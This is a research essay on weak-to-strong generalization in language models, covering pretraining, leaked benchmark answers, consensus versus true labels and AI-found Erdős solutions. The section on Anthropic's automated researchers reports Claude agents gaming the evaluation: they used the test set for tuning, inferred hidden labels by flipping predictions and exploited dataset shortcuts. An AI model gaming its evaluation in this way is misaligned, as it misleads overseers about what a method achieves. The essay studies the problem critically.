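Yao and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization in language models depends on pretraining. In their mathematical model, the concept to be learned is a single direction in a high-dimensional space. The supervisor's direction is roughly right, and the student has to find the true one.

Without pretraining, the student starts in a random direction, which in a space with many dimensions is almost always nearly perpendicular to the true one. With 10,000 dimensions, the angle between them is typically within about a degree of 90°. The noise in individual examples then outweighs the information about which way to move. Yao and colleagues show that if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, this student makes essentially no progress, even with correct labels.

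One theoretical analysis models pretraining as a search through unlabeled data for the direction in which the inputs vary most. If this is close enough to the true direction, the student starts where the weak labels pull it toward the true direction more strongly than the supervisor's errors pull it away. The student outperforms the supervisor, then stops improving because the remaining label errors keep it from getting closer. The proof guarantees this only when the student starts very close to the true direction, within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees in the worked examples. In simulations, the student could start up to about 50 degrees away.

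The students in Medvedev and colleagues' theory succeed without pretraining because their problem is easier. Gradient descent quickly finds the patterns that make up their target, while the concept Yao and colleagues chose has no simple trend for an untrained student to follow. Yao and colleagues think real language tasks are more like the hard case, which seems right for most tasks in weak-to-strong experiments.

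In this theory too, the student is pretrained only on unlabeled inputs, much as DINO was trained only on pictures. So even if pretraining is essential, leaked answers may not be.

### Testing hundreds of saved copies

In Yao and colleagues' tests on saved copies of Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, the students failed early on, then improved and leveled off, following the curve the theory predicts. Each student made one pass through 4,000 weak labels, and the team averaged the results over five runs.

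Pythia's developers saved copies much more often at the start of pretraining, so the first 15 copies cover only about the first 3% of it. At that point, the 6.9-billion-parameter model may well have been less capable than its 1-billion-parameter supervisor, which stayed the same throughout. If so, there was no gap to recover, and the early failures are weak evidence about whether a strong student can learn from a weak supervisor.

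The team also tested how well a linear probe could read the relevant concept from each copy. They recorded the model's internal activations at the last token of each text and trained the probe on correct labels. For comparison, they tried to predict the students' success from the model's evaluation loss, a standard measure of how well it predicts text. The table shows what share of the variation in students' accuracy each measure explains. The probe figures cover the first 50 copies.

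| Model and task | Probe accuracy | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 66% | 37% |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 90% | 26% |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 44% | 45% |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 56% | 35% |

Probe accuracy was the better predictor in three of the four cases, and the two measures were about equal in the fourth. But some of this correlation is built into the experiment, because the student is a linear layer on a frozen model and the probe is nearly the same classifier trained on correct labels. The correlation therefore partly shows that students do better when the accuracy they could reach with correct labels is higher.

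Neither measure can distinguish leaked answers from better representations, because a model gains both during pretraining and either would make the concept easier to decode with a probe.

For Pythia, though, the dates rule out the most direct kinds of leakage. Its training data, the Pile, was complete by the end of 2020, and both preference datasets come from papers that Anthropic published in 2022. Pythia can't have been trained on those datasets' labels or on later paraphrases of their items, yet its later copies still produced students that beat their supervisor.

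This is probably the best evidence that language models can beat weak supervisors without leaked test answers. Leakage in the broad sense is still possible, because the Pile contains plenty of ordinary writing in which people praise good advice and condemn harmful advice. OLMo's training data is more recent, so the dates don't give the same assurance that OLMo students never saw the test answers.

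The order of Pythia's training data is also public, so researchers could check whether students improve suddenly after the model trains on particular documents or gradually as its general ability grows. Sudden improvements would suggest that specific material leaked.

### Anthropic's datasets

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues released three datasets they had designed to be hard to solve from memory. The supervisor, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has half a billion parameters, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has 4 billion. Each dataset includes one test on similar data and another on different or harder data.

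| Task | Source of the training data | Different or harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better chatbot response | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Judge whether a math solution is correct | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Judge whether a program is correct | Easier problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

Most of the existing methods the team tried recovered only about 20% of the performance gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods on the chat task, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 23%. The team then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. In five days, the agents reached a PGR of 97% on the chat task, at a cost of about $18,000.

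### How well the datasets rule out memory

Wen and colleagues don't explain how they made sure that memorization alone wouldn't solve the datasets. They couldn't have searched the student's pretraining data, because Alibaba hasn't released it.

Some exposure is plausible. HelpSteer2 was publicly available in 2024, and Qwen3 came out in 2025. In Wu and colleagues' test, an older Qwen math model could complete a fifth of the 2024 AIME problems word for word. Qwen3-4B-Base is a different model, but if it has also memorized an AIME answer, it can judge a proposed solution from the last line without following any of the mathematics.

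The existing methods' low scores are some evidence that the student had no easily accessible leaked answers. One of these methods used only a carefully optimized prompt, and another trained the student without any outside labels. Both should have done well if leaked answers had been easy to elicit. But leaked answers sometimes emerge only after fine-tuning on correct labels. In that case, leakage would raise the ceiling and lower the existing methods' PGRs, so their low PGRs don't rule out leakage.

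The agents' methods relied heavily on what the student already knew. One method, with a PGR of 93%, searched the student's internal activations, without using labels, for a direction that gave consistent judgments when the two chatbot responses swapped places. The weak labels then helped determine which end of the direction meant "better" and which training examples to trust.

Another method, with a PGR of 78%, treated the student's initial preference as a starting probability and the weak label as unreliable evidence. Suppose the student thinks there is a 90% chance that response A is better, but the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor is right only 60% of the time on such examples, the probability for A becomes

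(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.86

The supervisor has barely changed the student's answer. If the supervisor were right 95% of the time, the probability for A would fall to 0.32. The method estimates how reliable the supervisor is on different examples, retrains the student on the revised labels, and repeats. The method would work equally well whether the student's initial preference came from memory or good judgment.

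A simpler method trained the student first on the half of the examples where the supervisor was most confident, then on all of them. It reached 68% without directly using the student's initial beliefs. The researchers had also tuned a method that trained on confident weak labels, but none of their tuned methods got above 23%. The agents may have done better because they found a better training schedule or because they had repeated access to the test scores, so their result is only tentative evidence that weak labels can achieve a lot by themselves.

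### Other shortcuts in the data

The agents could submit predictions as many times as they liked and see the PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, the data researchers use to tune a method. Some agents trained many models with different random seeds, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out the test labels for the five items they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether PGR rose.

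The method would therefore probably recover less than 97% of the gap on new questions. But it did more than exploit the chat test. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it recovered 94% of the gap on the math task and 47% on the coding task after the team adjusted its settings. The agents' second-best method recovered 75% on math but made the student worse on coding.

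The math and coding data also had shortcuts. On the math task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct. If five of eight proposed solutions give the answer 12, a model can mark those five correct without checking them. On the coding task, an agent grouped the programs by the language model that wrote them and worked out which groups were usually right. Agents also wrote and ran tests to find out which programs were correct, without using the supervisor or the student.

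Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used these tricks. Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting patterns in the math and coding data also did well on the harder test questions, so a new test from a similar source isn't enough to expose such methods. A method can achieve a high PGR without drawing on the student's understanding, even when the dataset contains no leaked answers.

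### A trial with Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system and a set of preferences about chatbot helpfulness. The score improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one based on probabilities, which had a PGR of 78% on the original chat task.

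Wen and colleagues think the method failed because the model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the supervisor's labels. They allowed the model only a one-token choice between A and B, and suspect letting it reason first might have worked better. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) later used AI agents to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, but the aim was to reduce problems such as sycophancy, so it didn't retest the weak-to-strong method.

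Less leakage could explain the poor result. A model is less likely to have memorized answers to a company's internal preference data than to a public dataset, and PGR was also low on OpenAI's private preference data. But existing methods did almost as badly on Anthropic's public chat data, where leakage was more likely. The agents had also developed their method on a much smaller model, and Anthropic tried only one of their ideas at production scale. A method fitted too closely to the original models and data could have failed in the same way, with or without leaked answers.

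## Who decides which benchmark answers are correct?

People decide most benchmark answers, often by a vote among a few paid workers. PGR measures how well a student matches those answers, so a student that predicts what competent people would say can score as high as one that reports the truth. Pretraining gives language models a lot of practice at that prediction.

### How dataset creators fix the labels

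The ETHICS collection tests moral judgments about everyday situations. In one scenario, a person asks someone to walk their dog, and the model has to judge whether "But the dog was walked 30 minutes ago" is a reasonable excuse. Workers wrote and first labeled the scenarios. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, then had other workers relabel each one and threw out those with too little agreement. The remaining scenarios have consensus labels, which are fixed by agreement among human annotators.

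*SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) used a similar method for questions about social situations. In one question, Robin plays a hero fighting a villain in the school play, and the model has to predict how others would feel afterwards. The correct answer is "hopeful that Robin will succeed", and a wrong one is "sorry for the villain".

In *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) built CoLA, a test of whether English sentences are acceptable, from example sentences in linguistics publications. They kept the original authors' judgments as labels instead of taking a vote.

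| Dataset | Who fixed the label | Agreement needed | How often other people matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, justice and deontology | 5 workers | At least 4 of 5 | No figure |
| ETHICS, virtue | 3 workers | All 3 | No figure |
| ETHICS, utilitarianism | 7 workers | A majority on every comparison | No figure |
| Social IQa, test set | 3 workers, then 5 more | A majority | 84% |
| CoLA | The linguist who published the sentence | None | 87% |

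Social IQa's human score of 84% comes from new workers who answered 900 of the test questions. A model that scores 90% is better than those workers at predicting the vote that set the correct answers, but it doesn't necessarily understand people better.

Five linguistics PhD students judged 200 sentences from CoLA, and their majority verdict contradicted 13% of the published labels. Individual students' judgments matched the majority verdict 93% of the time, compared with 87% for the published labels.

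Agreement rules remove independent mistakes much better than shared ones. Suppose each of five workers is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. If the researchers keep only questions on which at least four agree, about 1 in 2,000 of the remaining labels will be wrong. But if all five workers believe the same myth, they will agree on the wrong answer and the question will stay in the benchmark. The mistakes that remain therefore tend to be the ones people share, which are also the easiest for a model trained on human text to predict.

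The same filtering can make a benchmark look more settled than its subject is. *JCoLA* (2023) describes a Japanese version of CoLA whose creators asked people to judge 1,751 sentences from one group of sources. The creators then deleted the 380 sentences on which the majority disagreed with the published label, so agreement on the rest was 100%. On a separate sample without deletions, the majority matched only 79.5% of the labels.

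### Judgments, recorded facts and chess moves

In some tasks, human judgment determines which answer is correct. Linguists define acceptability by the judgments of native speakers, so if every speaker of English came to accept "Usually, any lion is majestic", the sentence would be acceptable. In SST-2, another of the 22 language datasets, the task is to label a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, and the correct label depends only on what the writer meant and how readers take it. In reward modeling, the correct label is the response that a human rater preferred.

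The ETHICS labels record people's opinions. For the utilitarianism part, workers ranked situations by how pleasant each would be for a typical person from the US. For the justice part, an explanation counts as reasonable if annotators could easily imagine an ordinary person giving it. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have answers independent of what people think.

In other tasks, people record a fact and can get it wrong. SciQ's answers come from science textbooks, and a worker who marked gamma decay as the least dangerous kind of radioactive decay would have been wrong. The textbook answer, alpha decay, depends on the unstated assumption that the source is outside the body. Alpha particles can't get through skin, so an external source does little harm. If someone inhales or swallows the source, alpha radiation is more damaging than beta or gamma. A student model that predicts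 the textbook answer will confidently pick "alpha decay", while one that works through the physics might be less sure.

Researchers who reuse a dataset can also change what counts as correct. ANLI has separate labels for statements that a text contradicts and statements that it neither supports nor contradicts. Burns and colleagues merged these two labels to get a yes/no task.

The best move in a chess position does not depend on anyone's opinion. The difficulty ratings of Lichess puzzles do depend on people, because the site treats each attempt as a game between the person and the puzzle. Under the standard rating formula, someone with a puzzle rating of 1800 has about a 7% chance of solving the puzzle rated 2253 from the earlier example. The rating covers the whole sequence of moves, so that person would find the first move more often. Still, a model that only predicted what such players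 do would fail many hard puzzles that a model looking for the best move could solve, so chess can distinguish these two kinds of student, which consensus labels mostly can't.

### A truthful student can score lower

Suppose a yes/no test has 1,000 questions and 5% of the labels are wrong. The weak supervisor matches 60% of the labels. The strong ceiling matches 100%, so it has learned to give the wrong answer on all 50 mislabeled questions.

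A student that predicts the consensus perfectly also matches all 1,000 labels, so its PGR is (100 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 1. A student that answers every question correctly matches only 950, because the annotators were wrong on the other 50, so its PGR is (95 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.875.

PGR alone can't show whether a student answers truthfully or predicts human opinion. A PGR of 0.875 could come from a perfectly truthful student, or from one that predicts human opinion but makes mistakes on 5% of the questions. If both students were perfect, they would give the same answers on the 950 questions with correct labels.

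If the ceiling still matches every label, the truthful student's PGR is

PGR = 1 − e / (1 − w)

where e is the share of wrong labels and w is the supervisor's accuracy. The same 5% of wrong labels matters more when the supervisor is better:

| Supervisor's accuracy | PGR of a truthful student | PGR of a consensus predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.875 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 1 |

These numbers hold only if the ceiling model can reproduce the wrong labels. If the errors were random, and no model had memorized them or could predict them, a ceiling model that knew the subject perfectly would also score 95%, and the truthful student's PGR would be 1.

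Burns and colleagues warn that a superhuman model supervised by humans could become a human simulator, which learns to output what a human would say instead of its own best answer. They expect that future models will probably be very good at this, since they will have learned so much about human behavior. Their experiments instead test whether a student copies a small model. They note that this may be harder than imitating humans, because pretraining includes no practice at imitating small models.

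If the labels record human consensus, the experiments could even reward a human simulator. A student that ignored its weak supervisor's mistakes and predicted what competent people would say would get a perfect score, but it would repeat people's mistakes on questions they get wrong. A high PGR on these datasets is good evidence that the student did not merely copy its supervisor, but very weak evidence that it would answer correctly where people are wrong.

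### How many labels are wrong

In the best-known audit, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten datasets of images, text and audio. They then showed flagged items to five workers and counted a label as an error if fewer than three chose it. By this rule, an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were errors.

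For IMDB, a set of film reviews labeled by sentiment, the label error rate was 2.9%, or 725 of 25,000 reviews. No answer got a majority on 552 of those reviews, so most of the counted errors are reviews that people read differently. The workers agreed that the opposite label was right for only 173 reviews, or 0.7% of the dataset.

The label error rate was higher for ImageNet's validation set, which Burns and colleagues used both to train and to test the image students. Workers rejected about 6% of its labels, and a smaller expert review suggested that the true figure is closer to 20%, largely because many photos fit more than one category. The stronger image student beat AlexNet by 7.6 points and fell 10.7 points short of its ceiling, so label errors are common enough to matter for gaps of this size. Part of the 10.7-point gap might exist because the ceiling model learned labeling habits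 from the validation labels, rather than because it recognizes objects better.

Newer audits mostly use language models to find suspicious items. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-focused model, describes a check of 69,168 benchmark questions. The team reviewed every question that at least one strong model got wrong and removed 5.3% of the total. The share removed ranged from 0.6% on one benchmark to 18.2% on a medical one. For about half of the removed questions, at least two judges blamed the answer key, which implies that about 2.6% of all questions had a wrong key.

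When models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, the models are often wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions where at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key listed a different one, then checked about 1,000 of them. The key was wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%, and most of the rest were uncertain. The 23.8% applies only to the flagged questions, so it is not the benchmarks' overall error rate.

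Automatic checks also miss many flaws. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compares several such checks with expert reviews of 373 MMLU questions. The experts had found nine flawed questions, and the checks caught between two and four of them.

Some labels are wrong because of how researchers built the benchmark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) gives examples from RM-Bench, which Anthropic's team used as a harder test for its chatbot-preference task. RM-Bench's creators take a good response, insert a flaw to make a bad one, and vary the style of both. Sometimes the response labeled better is so short that the detailed one is more useful despite its flaw, and a student that picks the detailed one is marked wrong.

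No published audit covers all 22 language datasets, and the available error rates vary too much between benchmarks to estimate the missing ones. The 5% error rate in the worked example is plausible for a dataset of this kind, but it could easily be too high or too low for any given one.

### Disagreement without a mistake

Counting every disputed label as an error assumes that each question has one right answer. Warstadt and colleagues attribute about 2 of the 13 percentage points of disagreement in CoLA to mistakes in converting scanned text, and the rest to missing context or real differences in dialect. A student who speaks a different dialect from the linguist who published a sentence can disagree about whether it is acceptable without either of them being wrong.

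People also differ on moral questions. In *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), 612 people said whether they agreed with the values, rights and duties listed for 100 situations. On average, they agreed with the listed items 81% of the time, and 30% of the time they said the list left out a perspective of theirs.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoided such cases. They left out moral dilemmas and divisive topics such as capital punishment, and sampled only English speakers from three countries. Annotators from India later labeled the short commonsense morality examples in another part of ETHICS, and their majority labels matched 93.9% of the original ones. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings rather than cultural differences.

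They also built a separate set of about 1,000 scenarios from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. They chose cases where the vote was close to even. The models of the time were poor at telling these from clear-cut cases, scoring from 56% to 69% on a measure where chance is 50%.

A student could also reach the majority's verdict for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares people's and language models' moral verdicts and the reasons they give for them, and it treats disagreement between annotators as meaningful. Accuracy against a majority label leaves out both the reasons and the minority view.

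This limits what we can learn from the two students in the worked example. On a disputed sentence or moral question, there may be no truth for the truthful student to report. The difference between truth and consensus matters most for recorded facts, where people can agree and still be wrong.

### Memorized keys and shared mistakes

A model that reproduces a known wrong label may have memorized the dataset. But it might also have learned the same misconception from human writing, or picked up the annotators' habits from other labeled examples.

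Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on ImageNet photos whose wrong labels workers had corrected. NASNet, a large model, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. None of the models had trained on these photos, so they could not have memorized the labels. But labeling mistakes follow patterns, since a tiger is more likely to be labeled "cheetah" than "CD player", and a large model may learn those patterns from its training labels.

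The ImageNet comparison probably exaggerates the effect, though, because the way labels were corrected gives ResNets an advantage. The team used a related model, ResNet-50, to find suspicious labels. This process also suggested an alternative label, which became the corrected one if workers approved it. Northcutt and colleagues found the same trend on a second image dataset, but they leave its cause open. They suggest that models may have learned habits from the training labels, and that developers may also have tuned larger models to do well on these particular test sets.

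Strong language models often reject wrong labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses. A model judge confirmed 191 labeling errors, and three other models disagreed with the human label on 73% to 83% of them. However, when two more model judges reviewed the same pairs, all three judges agreed on only 38 errors. In preference data, an "error" may just mean that language models and a person preferred different responses.

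Most audits of this kind are also likely to miss the labels that matter here, which are the wrong ones that models agree with. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) acknowledges that its method overlooks a bad question if every model's answer matches the key. If all the models had memorized the key's wrong answer, or shared the annotators' misconception, nobody would review the question.

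Accidental errors are a better test of memorization. Warstadt and colleagues estimate that scanning errors affect 1% to 2% of CoLA sentences, sometimes by dropping the mark that showed a sentence was unacceptable. Knowing English doesn't help a model predict which marks were dropped, so if it reproduces the resulting wrong labels much more often than chance, it has probably seen the file. CoLA's public development sets contain 1,043 sentences and would include only about 10 to 20 such errors. That may be enough to distinguish complete recall from guessing, but not to detect partial recall.

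In a weak-to-strong experiment, the student can also pick up annotators' habits from its supervisor, which learned from the benchmark's labels, including the wrong ones. To distinguish this from the effect of pretraining, researchers would need to test the student on questions known to be mislabeled, both before and after it trains on weak labels. If the student already gave the wrong labels before that training, pretraining would be the cause.

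### When copying people is the goal

One could object that imitation isn't a failure when people want an AI system to act on their preferences, because a model that reproduces those preferences faithfully has done what they wanted. It would be more worrying if the model replaced them with "correct" preferences that nobody had expressed. On this view, a student that predicts how human raters would judge chatbot responses has succeeded, and the complaint about consensus labels doesn't apply.

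This is right for tasks in which human judgment makes the answer correct, but Burns and colleagues are mainly concerned with tasks in which people know what outcome they want but can't tell which action will lead to it. Suppose a company wants secure payment software and asks reviewers to choose between two very long programs. The reviewers prefer the tidier one, which has a security hole that none of them can see. A model that copies their choice gives them a program they would reject if they understood it.

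Their plan also doesn't require anyone to settle what human values are. They assume it would be enough at first to get reliable answers to narrower questions, such as whether code is safe to run or whether a statement is true. For these questions, what people would say is only evidence about the correct answer.

The second part of the objection is that if reviewers are close to guessing, their choices carry almost no information about what they want, so it seems odd to train a model on them. It might be better to train the model to follow instructions on tasks that people can check, and then tell it to write secure software. That would work only if instruction following carried over to tasks people can't check. Burns and colleagues list faithful instruction following among the abilities they would want to elicit from a superhuman model, so they don't take this for granted. Their chess results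 give some reason for doubt, because training on easy puzzles did not make models better at hard ones.

The reward-modeling experiment can't settle this, because a higher PGR there means only that the student predicts the raters' preferences better. When the small supervisor mispredicts a preference, it may have misunderstood what the raters value, or it may have known what they value and misjudged the responses. Only the second mistake resembles the reviewers' mistakes in the software example, and the results don't distinguish between the two.

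## Would a pretrained model already contain answers to superhuman tasks?

A pretrained model probably contains the answers to some superhuman tasks. People sometimes write down an answer that nobody else notices, and a model can combine facts that no one person has put together. Other answers aren't written down anywhere because finding them takes a large amount of new computation or an experiment. A model can't have read those, but it may still be able to find them.

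### The argument that superhuman answers cannot leak

The warning from Burns and colleagues that superhuman knowledge may be latent rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Pretraining text records what people can do.
2. A superhuman answer is one that no person has produced.
3. So pretraining text can't contain it.
4. So the model either holds the answer as latent knowledge or doesn't have it at all.

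Step 1 becomes less true every year, because AI systems now write some of the text. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a number theory problem that apparently nobody had solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), a software engineer then had ChatGPT write up the result and posted it online. If a model is trained on that page, its training data will include an answer that no person found.

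In step 2, "superhuman" can mean that nobody has found the answer yet, that nobody could find it, or that nobody could check it. Neuroscientists don't know the result of an experiment before they run it, but they know it afterward. A proof may be too hard for anyone to find and still easy for a computer program to check. Burns and colleagues worry mainly about answers people can't check, such as whether a million lines of code are safe to run. Pretraining text can't contain that answer if the code didn't exist when the developer collected the text.

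Step 3 fails whenever someone wrote the answer down and nobody noticed. Step 4 leaves out the possibility that the model has no stored answer but could work one out.

### Answers that someone had already written down

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists more than 1,000 of them on a website and labels each one open or solved. "Open" means roughly that at least one mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one, so a problem labeled open may already have a published solution.

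In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The New York Times' *AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can* reports that GPT-5 had instead found existing solutions in textbooks and old papers, one of them in German, and that the executive deleted his post. That Christmas, Barreto and Price announced that an AI had solved problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper.

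In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report a more systematic test. In December 2025, they ran a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini on the 700 problems then listed as open. The agent produced 200 candidate solutions that the team could grade. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

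Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. The agent pointed to the existing solution for five of them and wrote its own for the other three, and the team later found older published solutions to those three. The remaining five solutions seemed new, though three solved only part of a problem. The team had counted nine new solutions before it searched the literature more carefully.

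Some of the older solutions were in places where few people would look. The answer to problem 1089 was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

These cases show that the answers were in print, but not that a model had memorized them. A system with web search could have looked them up. For the three rediscovered solutions, Feng and colleagues read the agent's reasoning logs and found no sign that it had copied the published versions. But they couldn't rule out that it had absorbed the ideas during pretraining, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

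Eight out of 13 probably overestimates how often "unsolved" problems have written answers. The 13 are the problems an AI solved, and Feng and colleagues conclude that they were open because they were obscure, not because they were hard. Specialists are much less likely to have overlooked a published solution to a famous problem.

Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark on this principle in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026, favoring interesting and difficult ones, and an AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in a form a computer can check. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). We would expect a low score if no answers had leaked, but scores would probably have been low anyway because Bloom picked hard problems.

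### Answers implied by scattered facts

Many documents can also together imply an answer that appears in none of them. The best-known test of this is BrainBench, from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). Each question pairs an abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a copy altered to give a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases". The task is to pick the real one.

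On 200 such pairs, 15 language models averaged 81.4%, while 171 neuroscience experts averaged 63.4%. Counting only the experts who knew most about each question's topic raised human accuracy to just 66.2%.

Luo and colleagues checked for memorization in three ways. They first compared how well an ordinary file-compression program shrank each passage with how well a language model predicted it. If a passage is hard to compress but the model predicts it very well, the model has probably memorized it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts didn't.

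This check can apparently detect a text that appeared many times in a model's training data, but not one that appeared once. For models with known training data, the researchers compared the scores of articles the model had trained on with those of articles it hadn't, and the two sets overlapped heavily.

The other two checks are more convincing. If preprints had leaked, models should have done better on papers from January 2023 than on papers from October 2023, and they didn't. A small model trained from scratch on published neuroscience, without preprints or any BrainBench items, also still beat the experts.

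So the models were probably not recalling the results, but the abstracts themselves may have helped them. Scientists write an abstract after they know the result, and the opening sentences often lead up to it. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were using the rest of the text. The comparison with the experts is fair because they read the same abstracts, but picking the result that fits an abstract is easier than predicting an experiment's result from its design.

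*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to real prediction. It used the setups of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all published after March 2025, and asked for predictions of their outcomes. Models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%.

The experts were much better than the models at knowing which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy was about 5% on experiments they considered unpredictable and about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, however predictable they rated the experiment. On BrainBench, by contrast, the models were more accurate when they were more confident. The results may differ partly because Luo and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities a model gave each text, while Sehwag and colleagues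 asked the models to rate their own predictions.

BrainBench also goes against the expectation that latent knowledge is hard to elicit. Most of these models were not fine-tuned for the task. The researchers only recorded which of the two abstracts was more predictable to each model. This works because the right answer is ordinary scientific writing, which the models had learned to predict.

### Outplaying the players in the data

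Chess is a simpler example of a model outperforming the people it learned from. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained small language models only on online games by players rated up to a certain level. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

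This happens because different players make different mistakes. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and 10% make each of six different errors. A model that always plays the most common move will be right every time, even though the average player is right only 40% of the time.

This works only if the model plays its most likely move, instead of choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities, and the players' mistakes differ. If most players make the same mistake, the model will too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stronger players' games weren't varied enough for the model to gain from combining them.

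The students in OpenAI's chess experiment might have benefited in the same way. They could have learned good moves from the human games in their pretraining data that most of the players would have missed in any one game. This kind of superhuman answer does leak, since it is already in the data and the model only has to take the most popular choice. It can't go far beyond human ability, though, because enough people have to find the right move to make it the most popular.

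### Answers that take new computation

In mathematics, answers implied by the pretraining data are hard to distinguish from new ones. Every theorem follows from axioms in thousands of textbooks, so in one sense the data implies the solution to every provable problem. In practice, the solutions differ in how much work it takes to derive them.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, is the clearest case of a model whose knowledge did not come from people. It started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing 44 million games against itself. Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), searched the trained network for concepts that affected its play but seemed new compared with human games. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four then did better on new positions of the same kind.

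With only four players, practice could explain some of the improvement. But AlphaZero trained without human games, so leakage can't explain its strength. Chess also has simple rules and an exact result for every game, which are advantages that most tasks don't offer.

Language models have done something similar in mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart. Quanta Magazine reports that the model used ideas from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation".

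This is a particularly good case because mathematicians generally believed the conjecture was true. Pretraining text therefore lacked the answer and probably pointed to the wrong one. A model that predicted expert opinion, as a student can learn to do from consensus labels, would have labeled the conjecture true.

The new proofs also build on human work to different degrees. Barreto told Feng and colleagues that the proofs he and Price obtained from GPT-5.2 Pro closely followed earlier human arguments. The unit-distance proof used tools that humans had developed but combined them in a new way.

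The amount of search also varies widely. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Price got the solution from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. Google DeepMind's best agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars per problem.

At the other extreme, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is about 100 years of work for a single agent if all of them ran the whole time. Their computer-checked proof, which OpenAI published in September 2026, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The 88 hours don't include the earlier training that made the agents good at mathematics, much of which was presumably reinforcement learning.

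It is unclear how much people contributed to the Navier–Stokes proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says the prompts Buckmaster gave its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

If Buckmaster is right, the method leaked in a way that searching the pretraining data would not reveal. The agents still had to carry out the method, so the proof would not be a memorized answer. But choosing a promising method is often the hardest part of solving a problem, so a hint about the method could have saved them a great deal of searching.

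### Counting successes in many attempts

Reinforcement learning is the most obvious way for a language model to learn things that people haven't shown it, because it rewards correct results instead of similarity to human text. Since 2025, researchers have argued about whether it creates new abilities or only sharpens ones the base model already has.

Most of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

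pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. A high pass@256 therefore means the model can already solve the problem, even if most of its attempts fail.

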